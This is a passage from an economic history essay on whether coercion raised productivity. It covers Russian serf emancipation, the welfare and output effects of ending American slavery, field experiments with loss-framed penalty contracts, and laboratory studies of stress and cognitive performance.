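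The evidence on the land reform is weaker than the evidence on emancipation. In the working paper, a simple comparison that ignored debt showed no clear loss on average. The government also changed how it collected harvest figures in 1883, the year after the land reform ended, so a change in the statistics could look like a fall in yields. When Markevich and Zhuravskaya used only earlier figures, the estimate based on debt still showed a loss, but the simple comparison did not. The result therefore depends on the assumption that provinces with indebted lords did not differ in other ways that affected harvests. In support of this assumption, officials in 1856 said that loans had nothing to do with a province's economic prospects, and debt before the reform was unrelated to yields.

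### Why lords kept an unproductive system

Lords had a reason to offer fixed dues if these could benefit both sides, and some did. The historian Tracy Dennison studied Voshchazhnikovo, an estate of the wealthy Sheremetev family where serfs traded actively. The family set up rules that limited its freedom to change the terms, and both its income and the serfs' welfare rose. Few other lords managed this. A family with many estates that expected to keep them for a long time had more to lose by breaking its word than a small landowner who needed money immediately.

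The historian Steven Hoch described how the landlord of Petrovskoe, an estate in Tambov province, relied on coercion to make serfs work. A record of punishments on one estate can show how a lord kept order, but not how much the same people would have grown if they had paid a fixed rent.

Russian Marxists often argued that serfdom had become unprofitable for the lords by 1861. Domar and Machina (1984), in *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom*, tested this claim with four theoretical models, which covered population growth, higher grain prices, limits on labor dues and the switch from labor to money payments. They also estimated what serfs were worth in different provinces, since buyers should have stopped paying for serfs if owning them had become a burden. Except in Lithuania, neither the models nor the prices supported the claim.

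This is compatible with a jump in output after abolition. In the invented example, the lord collects 80 over two years while the household holds back. If the law fixes the dues at 40 a year, the household works carefully in both years and ends up with 144 instead of 132, but the lord still gets 80. The peasants keep all the extra grain, and the lord loses the power to demand more. He therefore has no financial reason to want the reform, although the country as a whole would gain.

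Stanziani (2025), in *Empires of Labor*, also holds that coercion was profitable and that politics drove abolition. Yet he accepts that serfdom was producing diminishing returns by the early nineteenth century and that ending it revived the economy. The immediate impulse for abolition was Russia's recent defeat in the Crimean War by a coalition that included Britain and France. The Russian government concluded from the defeat that the country had fallen behind.

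### Too many reforms at once

The abolition of serfdom let peasants marry without permission, sign contracts and start businesses, and it ended lords' right to punish or imprison them. Comparing areas by their share of serfs measures the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot separate the effect of ending punishment from the effect of ending lords' power to raise dues. The comparison does suggest that peasants added more output once they were free than any extra grain lords had obtained through punishment.

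The effects of other reforms in the 1860s are easier to separate from those of emancipation when the reforms reached provinces at different times. Russia was also building railroads, reforming its courts and setting up elected local councils. Markevich and Zhuravskaya adjusted for these changes and for the weather, and the effect of emancipation remained statistically significant in 13 of 15 tests. The two exceptions were tests of industrial outcomes that adjusted for council spending. The councils began in 1864, and there are no industrial figures between emancipation and then, so the data cannot separate the councils' effect on industry from that of emancipation.

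The government freed the serfs in the Baltic provinces between 1816 and 1819 without giving them land, so researchers could in principle use these provinces to separate the effect of freedom from that of land reform. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that grain yields rose there by about as much as elsewhere. That would fit the view that freedom alone was enough, but with only three provinces and unreliable harvest figures before 1840, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

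Stanziani questions whether the emancipation of 1861 changed much. He argues in *Bondage* that peasants kept moving between estates under serfdom, and that the law still limited their movement after it ended. He is probably right about movement, since communes went on restricting it. But if little else changed either, it would be hard to explain why yields rose most where serfs had been most numerous.

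### A century and a half later

Alexander I considered freeing the serfs around 1820. In the working paper, Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculated that if he had done so, Russia would have been about 50 percent richer in 1913. Most of that gain comes from their assumption that the economy would also have grown faster in the following decades. If abolition had raised output only once and left growth unchanged, the gain would have been 18 percent.

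Some effects of serfdom seem to have lasted much longer. Buggle and Nafziger (2021), in *The Slow Road from Serfdom*, compared places in the former Russian Empire by how common serfdom was just before 1861. Where the share of serfs had been 25 percentage points higher, households today spend up to 17 percent less. In an earlier draft, *Long-Run Consequences of Labor Coercion* (2016), they used the monastery lands to argue that serfdom caused the difference, and linked it to unequal landownership, less investment in education and slower growth of towns. Comparing harvests does not capture these losses. The lords did not bear them either, and could profit from serfdom in their own lifetimes while their districts became poorer for generations.

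## What happened to output and welfare when American slavery ended

Harvests rose in Russia after the serfs became free, but farm output in the former American slave states fell by a third between 1860 and 1880. Planters may have used force productively, so its end could explain some of the fall, but freed people also chose to work less, and the Civil War destroyed much of the South's capital. Even if the end of force explained the whole fall, the harm to enslaved people from producing the extra crops could have exceeded the value of those crops.

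### Shorter hours, no more gangs and fewer mules

Landowners first tried to keep their plantations going with free labor. *The Ex-Slave in the Post-Bellum South* (Ransom and Sutch 1973) describes how landowners offered former slaves annual wage contracts, while insisting that Black people could not work productively without strict controls and corporal punishment. Freed people mostly refused to work in gangs, even for much higher pay. They also had reason to distrust their former owners. Hornbeck and Logan mention a Tennessee planter who promised two freedmen a share of the crop, then refused to pay them and ordered them off his land. Many families became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot by themselves and gave the landowner part of the harvest.

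Freed people worked fewer hours than they had under slavery. Ransom and Sutch, cited by Hornbeck and Logan, estimate that Black men cut their hours by 15 to 20 percent and Black women by 40 to 55 percent. Women spent much of this time on housework and childcare, which large plantations had centralized or discouraged. Farm statistics leave out this work. Ransom and Sutch attribute the fall in output to the withdrawal of labor, not to war damage.

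Robert Fogel thought efficiency had fallen too. *The Baptist Question Redux*, a blog post on economic history (Pseudoerasmus 2015), reports his estimate that output per farm worker fell by 31 to 43 percent. He attributed about two thirds of the fall to lower efficiency after the gangs broke up, and the rest to each worker having less improved land, fewer work animals and less other capital. So even if the war caused the whole loss of animals and equipment, that loss would directly explain at most a third of the fall in output.

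However, Fogel's figures count workers instead of hours, so shorter hours look like lower efficiency. The economist Jon Moen tried to adjust for this, using Ransom and Sutch's estimate that Black labor supply fell by 28 to 37 percent. The adjustment reduced his highest figure for the drop in output per worker from 43 percent to between 33 and 39 percent. If he is right, shorter hours explain only a small part of the fall. Ransom and Sutch dispute that productivity fell at all.

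Moen's estimates of the fall in total factor productivity also vary widely, from 13 percent when he measured quantities of crops and inputs to 35 percent when he used prices. The second method assumes that if cotton sells for the same price while land and labor get cheaper, growers must be using more land and labor per bale. It requires a price for labor in 1860, for which Moen used the wages of free men. Pseudoerasmus objects that planters did not pay slaves those wages. He shows that using the cost of a slave's upkeep, about $3 a month, would turn the fall into a large rise. That figure is no better, because it omits what the planter paid for the slave, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on the price chosen for labor.

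*The North-South Wage Gap, Before and After the Civil War* (Margo 2002) found that the pay of unskilled workers in the South fell by about 28 percent relative to the North. The gap had opened by 1866 and had not closed by 1900. Planters could replace mules and fences within a few years, so a gap this persistent suggests a permanent change, such as the loss of gang labor. But southern states also restricted where Black workers could go, which would have held wages down even if productivity had not changed.

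None of these figures shows that people picked cotton more slowly once nobody could whip them. Cotton made up less than 30 percent of southern farm output, and worms damaged the crop more after the war. The best direct evidence comes from the picking books of a family of Mississippi sharecroppers, analyzed by their grandson Trevon Logan, who is Hornbeck's co-author. Between 1952 and 1965, the sharecroppers' children picked about 120 pounds a day by hand in their late teens, close to the rates on plantations in the same region before the war. This is only one family, and its cotton may have been easier to pick. But their records suggest that people could work at roughly the old pace without an overseer, so more of the fall probably came from fewer hours and fewer people in the fields.

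### How output can fall while surplus rises

Hornbeck and Logan accept that output fell and ask what happened to costs. They calculate that an enslaved person produced about $60 a year, averaged across children and adults. The owner spent about $30 of this on upkeep, and the other $30 was the return on the slave's purchase price. Owners therefore used slave labor up to the point where one more person added $60 a year to output.

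Suppose that a year of slavery cost the enslaved person $100, meaning that nobody would have chosen that life and work for less. An owner who had to pay $100 would not have used that person to produce $60 worth of cotton. But slavery let the owner pay only $60, so he did, and each year the country bore $100 in costs to produce $60 worth of cotton.

A freed person in this calculation earns $40 as a farm worker, which just covers the cost of the work to them. Output falls by $20, from $60 to $40, but the cost of producing it falls by $60, from $100 to $40, so surplus rises by $40. More generally, the gain from freeing one person is the cost of slavery to that person minus the $60 that the owner paid. Output falls because the calculation assumes that enslaved workers are 50 percent more productive than free ones. That figure is at the upper end of the estimates, a choice that favors slavery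 in the comparison.

This also changes how to interpret the drop in total factor productivity. Farmers still knew how to run gangs, but no planter could afford to pay free people enough to work in one, which suggests that the gangs had cost more than they produced. Hornbeck and Logan add that an invention such as the cotton gin could make the country poorer in this sense, because it led planters to use more slaves.

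### Which assumption produces the range

There were 4 million enslaved people, and the country's GDP in 1860 was $4.17 billion. In the following table, only the cost of slavery to each enslaved person varies.

| How Hornbeck and Logan measure the cost | Cost per person | Gain per person | Total gain as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang work | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
| The same, plus the value of non-working hours | $180 | $120 | 12% |
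| Value of life, 100 times income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Value of life, 150 times income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Value of life, 200 times income | $560 | $500 | 48% |

The lowest figure, $100, is two and a half times $40, because contracts after emancipation offered about two and a half times the ordinary wage for gang work. Most people still turned down this higher wage, which compensated only for the harder work, not for captivity, beatings or the sale of children. The second figure adds $80 for the hours when enslaved people were not working but still had no control over their lives.

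The higher figures use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from the extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. If a worker would accept an additional 1 percent chance of dying each year for a raise of one and a half times their salary, the value is 150 times their salary. For someone earning $40 a year, this comes to $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest.

Hornbeck and Logan base their main range for the gain, 4 to 35 percent of GDP, on the $100 and $420 figures. They compare this to 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the time. For the upper figure, they in effect assume that being enslaved is as bad as death. They acknowledge that this may be too high or too low, but point out that people often risked their lives to escape. With an interest rate of 5 percent instead of 7, the cost would be $300 a year and the gain 23 percent of GDP.

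With a cost of $420, slavery would have broken even only if the average slave had sold for about $5,600, far more than actual prices. With a cost of $100, the break-even price falls to $1,000, and one estimate of the actual average in 1860 is $750. Hornbeck and Logan use a lower price, about $430, because buyers in 1860 were also paying for expected future increases in value. If the full $750 reflected what owners were extracting at the time, the lowest estimate of the gain would drop from 3.8 to about 1.7 percent of GDP, and the highest from 35 to about 32 percent. The claim that slavery was very inefficient therefore depends on counting more than the strain of gang work. Counting more seems reasonable, given how much else slavery took from people.

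### What happens when freed people can move

Hornbeck and Logan assume the freed person stays in farming at $40 a year, so output has to fall. Allen and colleagues instead let freed people choose where they work and what kind of work they do. Their model covers every U.S. county in 1860 and divides the economy into farming, manufacturing and services. Free workers weigh pay against how pleasant a place or job is, while slaveholders consider only profit.

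They removed slavery one step at a time to find where the gains come from. The table gives output in dollars per person and the welfare of the enslaved as a multiple of its level under slavery.

| | Farming | Manufacturing | Services | GDP | Welfare of the enslaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 144 | 61 | 87 | 292 | 1.0 |
| Enslaved people choose how much to work | 136 | 63 | 90 | 289 | 4.6 |
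| They also keep all their earnings | 151 | 65 | 94 | 310 | 8.3 |
| They also choose their job and home, in the South only | 132 | 71 | 98 | 301 | 9.9 |
| They can also move to the North | 136 | 77 | 105 | 318 | 12.9 |

In the model, ending forced effort lowers GDP by only 0.9 percent. The drop is surprisingly small given that slaveholders in the model made people work about twice as much as they would have chosen to at the same pay. Allen and colleagues explain that force was weak outside farming, so in many places workers in other sectors would have done more without it. Output rises in the next step because people work more when they keep what they earn.

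The last two steps show the effect of letting freed people move. Slaveholders had concentrated people in farming partly because it was easier to force them to work there than in a workshop. When freed people can choose, the share in farming falls from 83 to 39 percent. But if they have to stay in the South, GDP falls by 2.9 percent from the previous step, because many leave highly productive but unhealthy cotton districts for more pleasant places where they produce less. GDP ends up 9.1 percent above its level under slavery only when they can also go north, where their labor is worth more. Farming loses about $8 per person compared with slavery, while manufacturing gains $16 and services $18.

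In the model, 69 percent of former slaves move north, but most actually stayed in the South. The row for the South only, with a GDP gain of 3.4 percent, is therefore probably a better guide to what emancipation could have achieved at the time. Allen and colleagues compared their predictions with the 1870 census and found that the Black population had moved less freely than the model assumes. They suggest that family ties, racial violence and the Black Codes, laws restricting freed people, may have kept people where they were. The model also predicts a 29 percent fall in southern farm output, close to the actual fall of a third, but much of the predicted fall comes from a migration that had hardly begun by 1880.

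The welfare gain of roughly 1,200 percent is the raise that would make an enslaved person as well off as a free one. It would increase their annual pay, mostly in food and shelter, from $61 to $788. The percentage is so large partly because the starting pay is so low. It also depends on how strongly people dislike working more than they would choose to, which Allen and colleagues estimated from army forts that employed free workers alongside slaves rented from their owners. The forts paid 18 percent less for a slave than for a free worker in the same job, apparently because they also fed and housed the slave. The researchers treated this 18 percent as the share of output that the slave received.

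In the model, an owner would leave workers so little only if their willingness to work hardly depended on pay. Such workers would also need very high pay to make up for overwork, so the one estimate from the forts raises both the value that owners took and the harm from forced effort. The gains remained large when the researchers tried other plausible values. They regard the total as a lower bound because it leaves out violence and humiliation that did not affect how much people worked. Free workers lose 0.7 percent of their welfare in the model because they face more competition for jobs.

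### Can freedom have a price in dollars?

In *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, the economist DeLong agrees that emancipation was a net gain but questions what the dollar figure measures. Output fell, so the figure does not represent a rise in the goods that people could buy. It does not measure well-being either, because it gives a dollar lost by a rich slaveholder the same weight as a dollar gained by someone who had almost nothing. DeLong would prefer to add up well-being directly, counting each person equally and treating an extra dollar as mattering less to the rich.

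The estimated welfare effect of emancipation also depends on whether one asks what freed people could pay to stay free or what they would have to be paid to give up their freedom. A freed person who earned $40 a year and needed $30 to live could pay at most $10 a year to stay free, less than the $30 a year that the former owner had lost. By that measure, emancipation would look like a loss, but the measure mainly reflects how poor freed people were. Someone who was already free might refuse to become a slave for $420 a year, or for any sum. Allen and colleagues ask how much more an enslaved person would need to be paid to be as well off as in freedom, so their answer isn't limited by what that person could afford.

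Hornbeck and Logan argue that the survival of slavery does not show that it was efficient. Enslaved people often could not pay owners enough for their freedom, but owners could not have paid free people enough to become slaves either. Hornbeck and Logan chose not to measure welfare because earlier debates got stuck on how to weigh one person's happiness against another's. They also note that GDP misses much of the value of other improvements, such as antibiotics, which cost little but save many lives. This is a good reason to count the harm of slavery, but it does not make the 35 percent comparable to a 35 percent rise in income, because freed people could not spend it and most of them remained very poor.

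## Field experiments that pay workers with penalties instead of bonuses

Historical records rarely show how much coerced workers would have produced without the threat of punishment. Experiments come closer to showing this because researchers can choose at random which workers face a penalty. Researchers cannot use physical punishment, so the penalties are sums of money. Most of these experiments keep pay the same and change only how or when the employer presents it, to test whether people work harder to avoid losing money than to gain it.

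### The same pay as a bonus or a penalty

Nosenzo (2016), in *Employee incentives*, gives the example of a job that pays $20 plus a $10 bonus for reaching a target. The employer could instead offer $30 and deduct $10 from anyone who misses the target. Either way, the worker earns $30 for reaching the target and $20 for missing it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, effort depends only on the gap between the two outcomes, so the wording should make no difference.

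The wording does matter if people are loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than an equal gain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky formalized this idea in 1979. In their theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, such as the pay they already think of as theirs. The bonus contract sets this point at $20, and the penalty contract, also called a loss-framed contract, sets it at $30. The loss-aversion coefficient is the weight people give a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain. In *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2015) measured this coefficient in students using choices between gambles and found a median of 1.59.

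In this invented example, the coefficient is 2. As in Imas and colleagues' model, the worker values the money itself and also feels the gain or loss. Trying harder raises the chance of reaching the target, but each percentage point takes more effort than the last. The worker would pay 20 cents to avoid the effort for the 50th point and 30 cents to avoid that for the 75th.

Each point adds 10 cents to expected pay. Under the bonus contract it also adds 10 cents' worth of pleasure, so the worker stops at 50 percent. Under the penalty contract each point instead prevents 20 cents' worth of disappointment, and the worker goes on to 75 percent.

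| | Bonus contract | Penalty contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that is certain | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Chance of reaching the target | 50% | 75% |
| Average pay beyond $20 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Pleasure of gaining or pain of losing | +$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Burden of the effort | −$5.00 | −$11.25 |
| **Value of the job to the worker** | **$25.00** | **$11.25** |

The penalty makes the worker try harder but lowers the value of the job by $13.75. If workers foresee this and can work elsewhere, the employer must raise the basic pay by $13.75, and will also pay out $2.50 more on average because workers reach the target more often. The penalty contract is then worth using only if a success brings the employer more than $65. With a coefficient of 1.59, the worker would stop at about 65 percent, so the employer would also gain less.

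### Factory workers and teachers

Tanjim Hossain and John List published the first influential field test in 2012. In a Chinese factory, they offered bonuses to individual inspectors for 4 weeks and to teams of production workers for 8 or 16 weeks, describing the money as either a gain or a possible loss. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss framing appeared to raise the teams' output but had little effect on individuals. Perhaps workers didn't want to lose their teammates' bonuses, but the difference could also be chance.

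*Framing manipulations in contests* (Hong, Hossain and List, 2015) reports a later factory experiment in which teams competed for a bonus. The team under the loss frame was at least 35 percent more likely to win, although its average output was only slightly higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small advantage can decide a close contest, but an employer who sells the output cares more about the average. Workers made fewer defective goods as their output rose, so the prospect of the bonus did not seem to make them careless.

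Fryer and colleagues tested loss framing on teachers in nine schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois, over two school years. They based bonuses on how much a teacher's students improved in mathematics compared with similar students at other schools. Some teachers received their bonus at the end of the year, while others received a lump sum at the start and had to return some or all of it if their students did not improve enough.

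Over both years, scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations under the loss frame and by 0.051 under the ordinary bonus. These gains would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th and the 52nd, respectively. The gain under the ordinary bonus is too small to distinguish from zero, and the margins of error of the two gains overlap widely. The loss frame did better on average, but the evidence that the framing itself mattered is weak.

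All of the effect came from the first year, when scores rose by 0.234 standard deviations under the loss frame and 0.1 under the bonus. Neither incentive worked in the second year, by which time teachers and students had moved between the groups. That movement may have made the comparison less reliable, but Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not replicate. An earlier draft, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2012), reported gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations from paying teachers in advance.

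Teaching depends heavily on care, so on Fenoaltea's theory we might expect a threat to harm it. The teachers' students did no worse in mathematics, and there were some signs that teachers who had faced the loss frame in the first year continued to teach better for several years. But a teacher who may have to return a bonus has much less to fear than an enslaved craftsman. About 90 percent of teachers volunteered, and their union had agreed to the contracts.

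### Car dealers who sold fewer cars

*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that probably reduced output. It was run with a car manufacturer that paid its independent dealers monthly bonuses, based on separate sales targets for two groups of models. A dealer who sold at least 110 percent of the target for a group received $700 or $800 for every car in that group sold that month. At the average target, selling the car that reached this threshold earned the dealer a bonus of $22,300 for one group and $12,000 for the other.

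The manufacturer wanted to pay all its dealers their bonuses in advance and take back whatever they failed to earn. The researchers recommended a trial first, and 294 dealers volunteered. For four months from May 2017, 140 of them received the bonus in advance, an average of $37,395 a month, while the other 154 still received it afterward.

The prepaid dealers sold 2.31 fewer cars a month (3.8 percent) than they would have if their sales had changed in line with the other dealers'. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.9 fewer cars to 0.3 more. This is only suggestive evidence that prepayment reduced sales, but it makes a large increase unlikely. The dealers were a self-selected quarter of those in the bonus program, and the existing bonuses may already have been large enough to get them to do whatever was worth doing to sell more cars.

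The drop came mainly from the models with the smaller bonus. Average sales of the models with the larger bonus hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target. Some sold enough to pass it, while others sold less and may have turned to the smaller-bonus models. Dealers can also delay a sale until the next month, when it may count toward a target they have a better chance of reaching. Pierce and colleagues argue that loss framing gives people a stronger reason to avoid losses, and that selling more cars is only one way to do this.

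Suppose a dealer earns $1,000 on each car and a further $5,000 for selling at least ten. A cautious plan always sells ten. A bolder plan sells fourteen cars four times out of five and eight the rest of the time, for an average of 12.8. The bolder plan earns $2,800 more on average from the per-car payments but adds a one in five chance of missing the target.

If the dealer weighs gains and losses like the worker in the earlier example, reaching the target is worth $10,000 when the money is a bonus and $15,000 when the dealer already has it. The added risk therefore counts as a cost of $2,000 under the bonus and $3,000 under the penalty. The dealer chooses the bolder plan under the bonus and the cautious one under the penalty, so replacing the bonus with the penalty lowers average sales from 12.8 cars to 10.

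Loss framing is more likely to work in simple tasks, where the only way to avoid a loss is to produce more. Pierce and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why loss framing has done better in laboratories, where people usually face simple choices about effort. The same applies to harsher threats. Soviet prisoners whose food depended on a quota could protect themselves by overstating their output instead of producing more.

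### Badges and bonuses for gig workers

Researchers have also tested clawbacks on people who find jobs through an app. Under a clawback, workers lose a reward if they do not complete their tasks. *Study reveals surprising way to motivate digital gig economy workers* (Manne, 2024) describes 12 field trials that Ram Ramesh, Niam Yaraghi and Giri Kumar Tayi ran on a large platform. Money and digital badges each increased participation, but adding badges to money weakened the effect of the money. Ramesh attributes this to low-paid workers feeling shortchanged when they get praise instead of more pay.

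Describing the money as something workers could lose had no significant effect on participation. Loss framing did make the badges more effective, which is odd if loss aversion is mainly about money. Perhaps workers hardly think about a badge until someone threatens to take it away. The trials did not measure whether the workers also did their jobs faster or better.

### What the experiments show when combined

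Pierce and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 experiments by Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy (2022), which found that the productivity gain from describing pay as a possible loss differed greatly between the laboratory and the field. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Average gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory tasks in field settings | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
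| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Laboratory, adjusted for missing studies | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |

The last row adjusts for publication bias. If twenty laboratories run small studies of something that has no effect, one or two may find a large gain by chance, and journals are most likely to publish those results. The smaller studies of loss framing did report larger effects, as we would expect if there were publication bias. The adjustment adds the small studies with weak results that seem to be missing, and almost all of the laboratory effect disappears. The interval is still wide, so a moderate effect in the laboratory remains possible.

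Ferraro and Tracy also ran their own experiment with 268 students, who counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones. Under the bonus contract, students received 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. Under the penalty contract, they received $25 in cash at the start and gave back 25 cents for each grid short of 100. They completed 30.2 grids in four minutes under the penalty contract and 29.3 under the bonus contract, a difference of 3 percent.

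de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2017), in *Bonus versus penalty*, found no effect at all among 853 online workers. The workers translated words into number codes, for either $0.50 plus a $1.50 bonus or $2.00 minus a $1.50 penalty. Three earlier studies with large effects had not told people the exact target, so de Quidt and colleagues announced the target to some workers and not to others. Workers who did not know the target encoded an average of 41 words under the penalty and 40 under the bonus. Those who knew it encoded 38 and 39. Even the most loss-averse workers did not respond to the wording.

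The workers did respond to having $1.50 at stake, since another group, who were paid $0.50 regardless of output, encoded far fewer words. Whether the $1.50 was called a bonus or a penalty made almost no difference, as the formal models of coercion assume.

### Who accepts a penalty contract

In theory, loss-averse workers should demand extra pay to accept a penalty contract. de Quidt (2018), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, found no sign of this in six experiments that recruited online workers. In four of the experiments, people were more likely to accept the job when the offer described the pay as a penalty. An earlier version, *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014), reported the increase as 25 percent.

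Imas and colleagues found a similar result with students who moved sliders on a screen to earn a T-shirt. In the first experiment, students who had the shirt on their desk and could lose it completed 17.3 sliders, compared with 15.4 for those who had yet to receive it. In a second experiment, other students gave up an average of $2.54 to work under the loss contract and $1.76 to work under the bonus contract. The more loss-averse students seemed willing to give up the most.

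Imas and colleagues suggest that people may choose the loss contract to make themselves work harder later. They cite Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that workers would accept "dominated" contracts that raised their performance. A dominated contract never pays more than the alternative for the same work and sometimes pays less. For example, a typist could earn $1 a page every day, or $1 a page on days with at least twenty pages and 50 cents a page on other days. Someone who expects to be tempted to stop early tomorrow might choose the second contract today.

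A worker who chooses such a penalty uses it to carry out their own plan, which is very different from facing a penalty that an overseer has chosen. But the published version of *Your Loss Is My Gain* reports that self-commitment does not seem to explain why more people accept penalty contracts than bonus contracts. A simpler possible explanation is that an offer looks more generous when it begins with the larger sum.

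Experience with both contracts may also change which one people prefer. Ferraro and Tracy let their students try both before choosing one for a final round. Two thirds chose the bonus, 22 percent chose the penalty and the rest had no preference. The penalty raised output noticeably only among those who preferred it, who had been less productive than the others under the bonus. An employer who offered only penalty contracts would therefore risk putting off most workers to get more output from a minority.

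Loss framing may hurt workers less than it hurt the worker in the invented example. Bulte, List and Van Soest (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges*, compared 1,000 workers in Uganda. They found that the loss frame raised output and estimated that it lowered workers' welfare modestly. But an experiment that lasts an hour or so is a poor guide to how people would feel after a year of deductions.

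### Cheating, lost trust and quitting

Penalties also give people a stronger reason to cheat. In a laboratory experiment that Gilles Grolleau, Martin Kocher and Angela Sutan published in 2016, loss framing increased cheating but did not raise actual output. An employer who looked only at reported output could have mistaken the cheating for hard work.

Nosenzo thinks that penalty contracts raise productivity but damage relations between employers and staff. He takes their rarity as a sign that employers are wary of this damage. Judging by the meta-analysis, which came out after his review, firms may also avoid these contracts because the gains are small. Krasteva (2025), in *Bonus or penalty contracts in relative performance schemes*, warns that pay schemes can lead to stress and disengagement when businesses overlook how differently people respond to bonuses and penalties.

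There is little direct evidence about quitting. Most laboratory tasks last less than two hours, and people seldom quit a job that is about to end. None of the prepaid car dealers asked to leave the trial, but 336 others had refused to join it and 597 had not replied. Many of them apparently wanted to avoid the extra accounting, so their absence is weak evidence of how much they feared a loss.

### How far a deduction is from a beating

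These experiments measure only a small part of coercion. The workers could refuse the job and usually leave it, the stakes were money or small prizes, and nobody was hurt. A car dealer who missed the target repaid money that he would not have received under the old system either. An enslaved picker who missed a quota lost her physical safety, which no employer had given her. The experiments therefore cannot show whether threats of physical harm make people work harder or work less well.

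Field experiments show that a penalty isn't much more effective than a bonus of the same size. A slaveholder's advantage came instead from being able to impose far larger penalties on people who could not leave.

The managers of the Norilsk camp cut the basic ration to provide "bonus bread". They could just as well have kept the full ration and withheld bread from prisoners who fell short, calling it a penalty. Those prisoners would have gone equally hungry.

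## Laboratory evidence on fear, stress and complex thinking

Psychology experiments can frighten people more than the pay experiments did, because volunteers will agree to risk electric shocks, hold a hand in icy water or give a speech to judges. These experiments help test Fenoaltea's claim that anxiety spoils careful work. On average, stressed people do somewhat worse at tasks that make heavy demands on memory, but as well or better at several others.

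### Yerkes and Dodson's mice

*The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908) reports the most famous experiment on this question. The researchers trained 40 mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, giving a mouse an electric shock through its feet if it started into the black box. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it made no mistakes for three days in a row, and the researchers counted the trials it needed before the mistakes stopped. They made the task harder by making the two boxes more alike in brightness.

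| Task | Shocks tried (units) | Mice per shock | Shock with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Five, from 135 to 420 | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | About 125, 300 and 500 | 4 | 300 |
| Hard | Four, from 135 to 420 | 2 | 195 |

Yerkes and Dodson expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks began to injure the mice. This is roughly what happened on the easy task, but on the hard task the mice learned fastest with a fairly weak shock. Mice that got strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but "were less careful". Fenoaltea would expect both results.

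The evidence is thin, however. The hard task had only two mice per shock level, so one slow learner could have changed the result. Comparing the easy and medium tasks doesn't help much either. Learning on the medium task slowed at about 500 units, but no mouse on the easy task got more than 420, so learning on that task might also have slowed at 500. On the medium task, mice also did worse with the weak shock than with the strong one, and only one of the four given the weak shock had learned the task after 20 days.

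The experiment also measured how fast mice learned, but an experienced worker has already learned the job. If a worker has pruned vines for ten years, the vineyard owner wants to know whether fear makes the cuts worse.

### How the result became a general law

Textbooks turned these results into the "Yerkes-Dodson law", which usually means that people perform best at a moderate level of stress or arousal, so that a graph of performance forms an upside-down U. Yerkes and Dodson did not measure arousal, and their results for the easy task do not form this curve. EBSCO's *Yerkes-Dodson law*, a reference article, still attributes the curve to them and links it to three states that some psychologists call "disenchantment, flow, and frazzle".

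*From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U* (Hancock and Ganey, 2003) calls the original Yerkes-Dodson study "more cited than read" and only loosely related to how people perform under stress. *Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how the law's meaning had changed since 1908. More than 200 works have cited that article, and in *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017), Teigen complains that the share of correct citations fell as the total grew.

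The general version of the law is also hard to refute. If a threat makes someone work better, they must have been below the best level of stress, and if it makes them work worse, they must have gone past it. Either result fits the law unless researchers work out beforehand what the best level is.

### Mental tests after a stressful experience

Experiments on people are better evidence. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 of them, with 2,486 participants. Each compared people who had been through something stressful with people who had not, on tests of the abilities used to plan and control actions. The last column of the table converts each effect into the average stressed person's rank among unstressed people.

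| Ability | Example of a test | Effect of stress (standard deviations) | Rank of the average stressed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether each letter matches the one three places back | −0.20 | 42nd percentile |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 | 38th percentile |
| Cognitive inhibition | Attend to one thing and ignore another | −0.21 | 42nd percentile |
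| Response inhibition | Press a button quickly, but hold back at a signal | +0.30 | 62nd percentile |

Stress reduced working memory by 0.30 standard deviations when the test demanded a lot of it, and had no clear effect otherwise. Shields and colleagues scored the severity of the stress from 0, for experiences such as watching a stressful video, to 4, for an hour in a mock prisoner-of-war camp or 90 minutes of chilling. Each step up the scale lowered working memory by a further 0.13 standard deviations. Effects were also larger in more carefully designed experiments, but the score for careful design included the severity of the stress, so this partly repeats the finding about severity.

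The other results are less secure. Only six experiments tested flexibility, and the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a loss of 0.58. A later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found that stress briefly made switching between tasks easier. In a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) objected that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized many of the inhibition tests, which could have produced the contrast between the two kinds of inhibition. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories came from earlier research.

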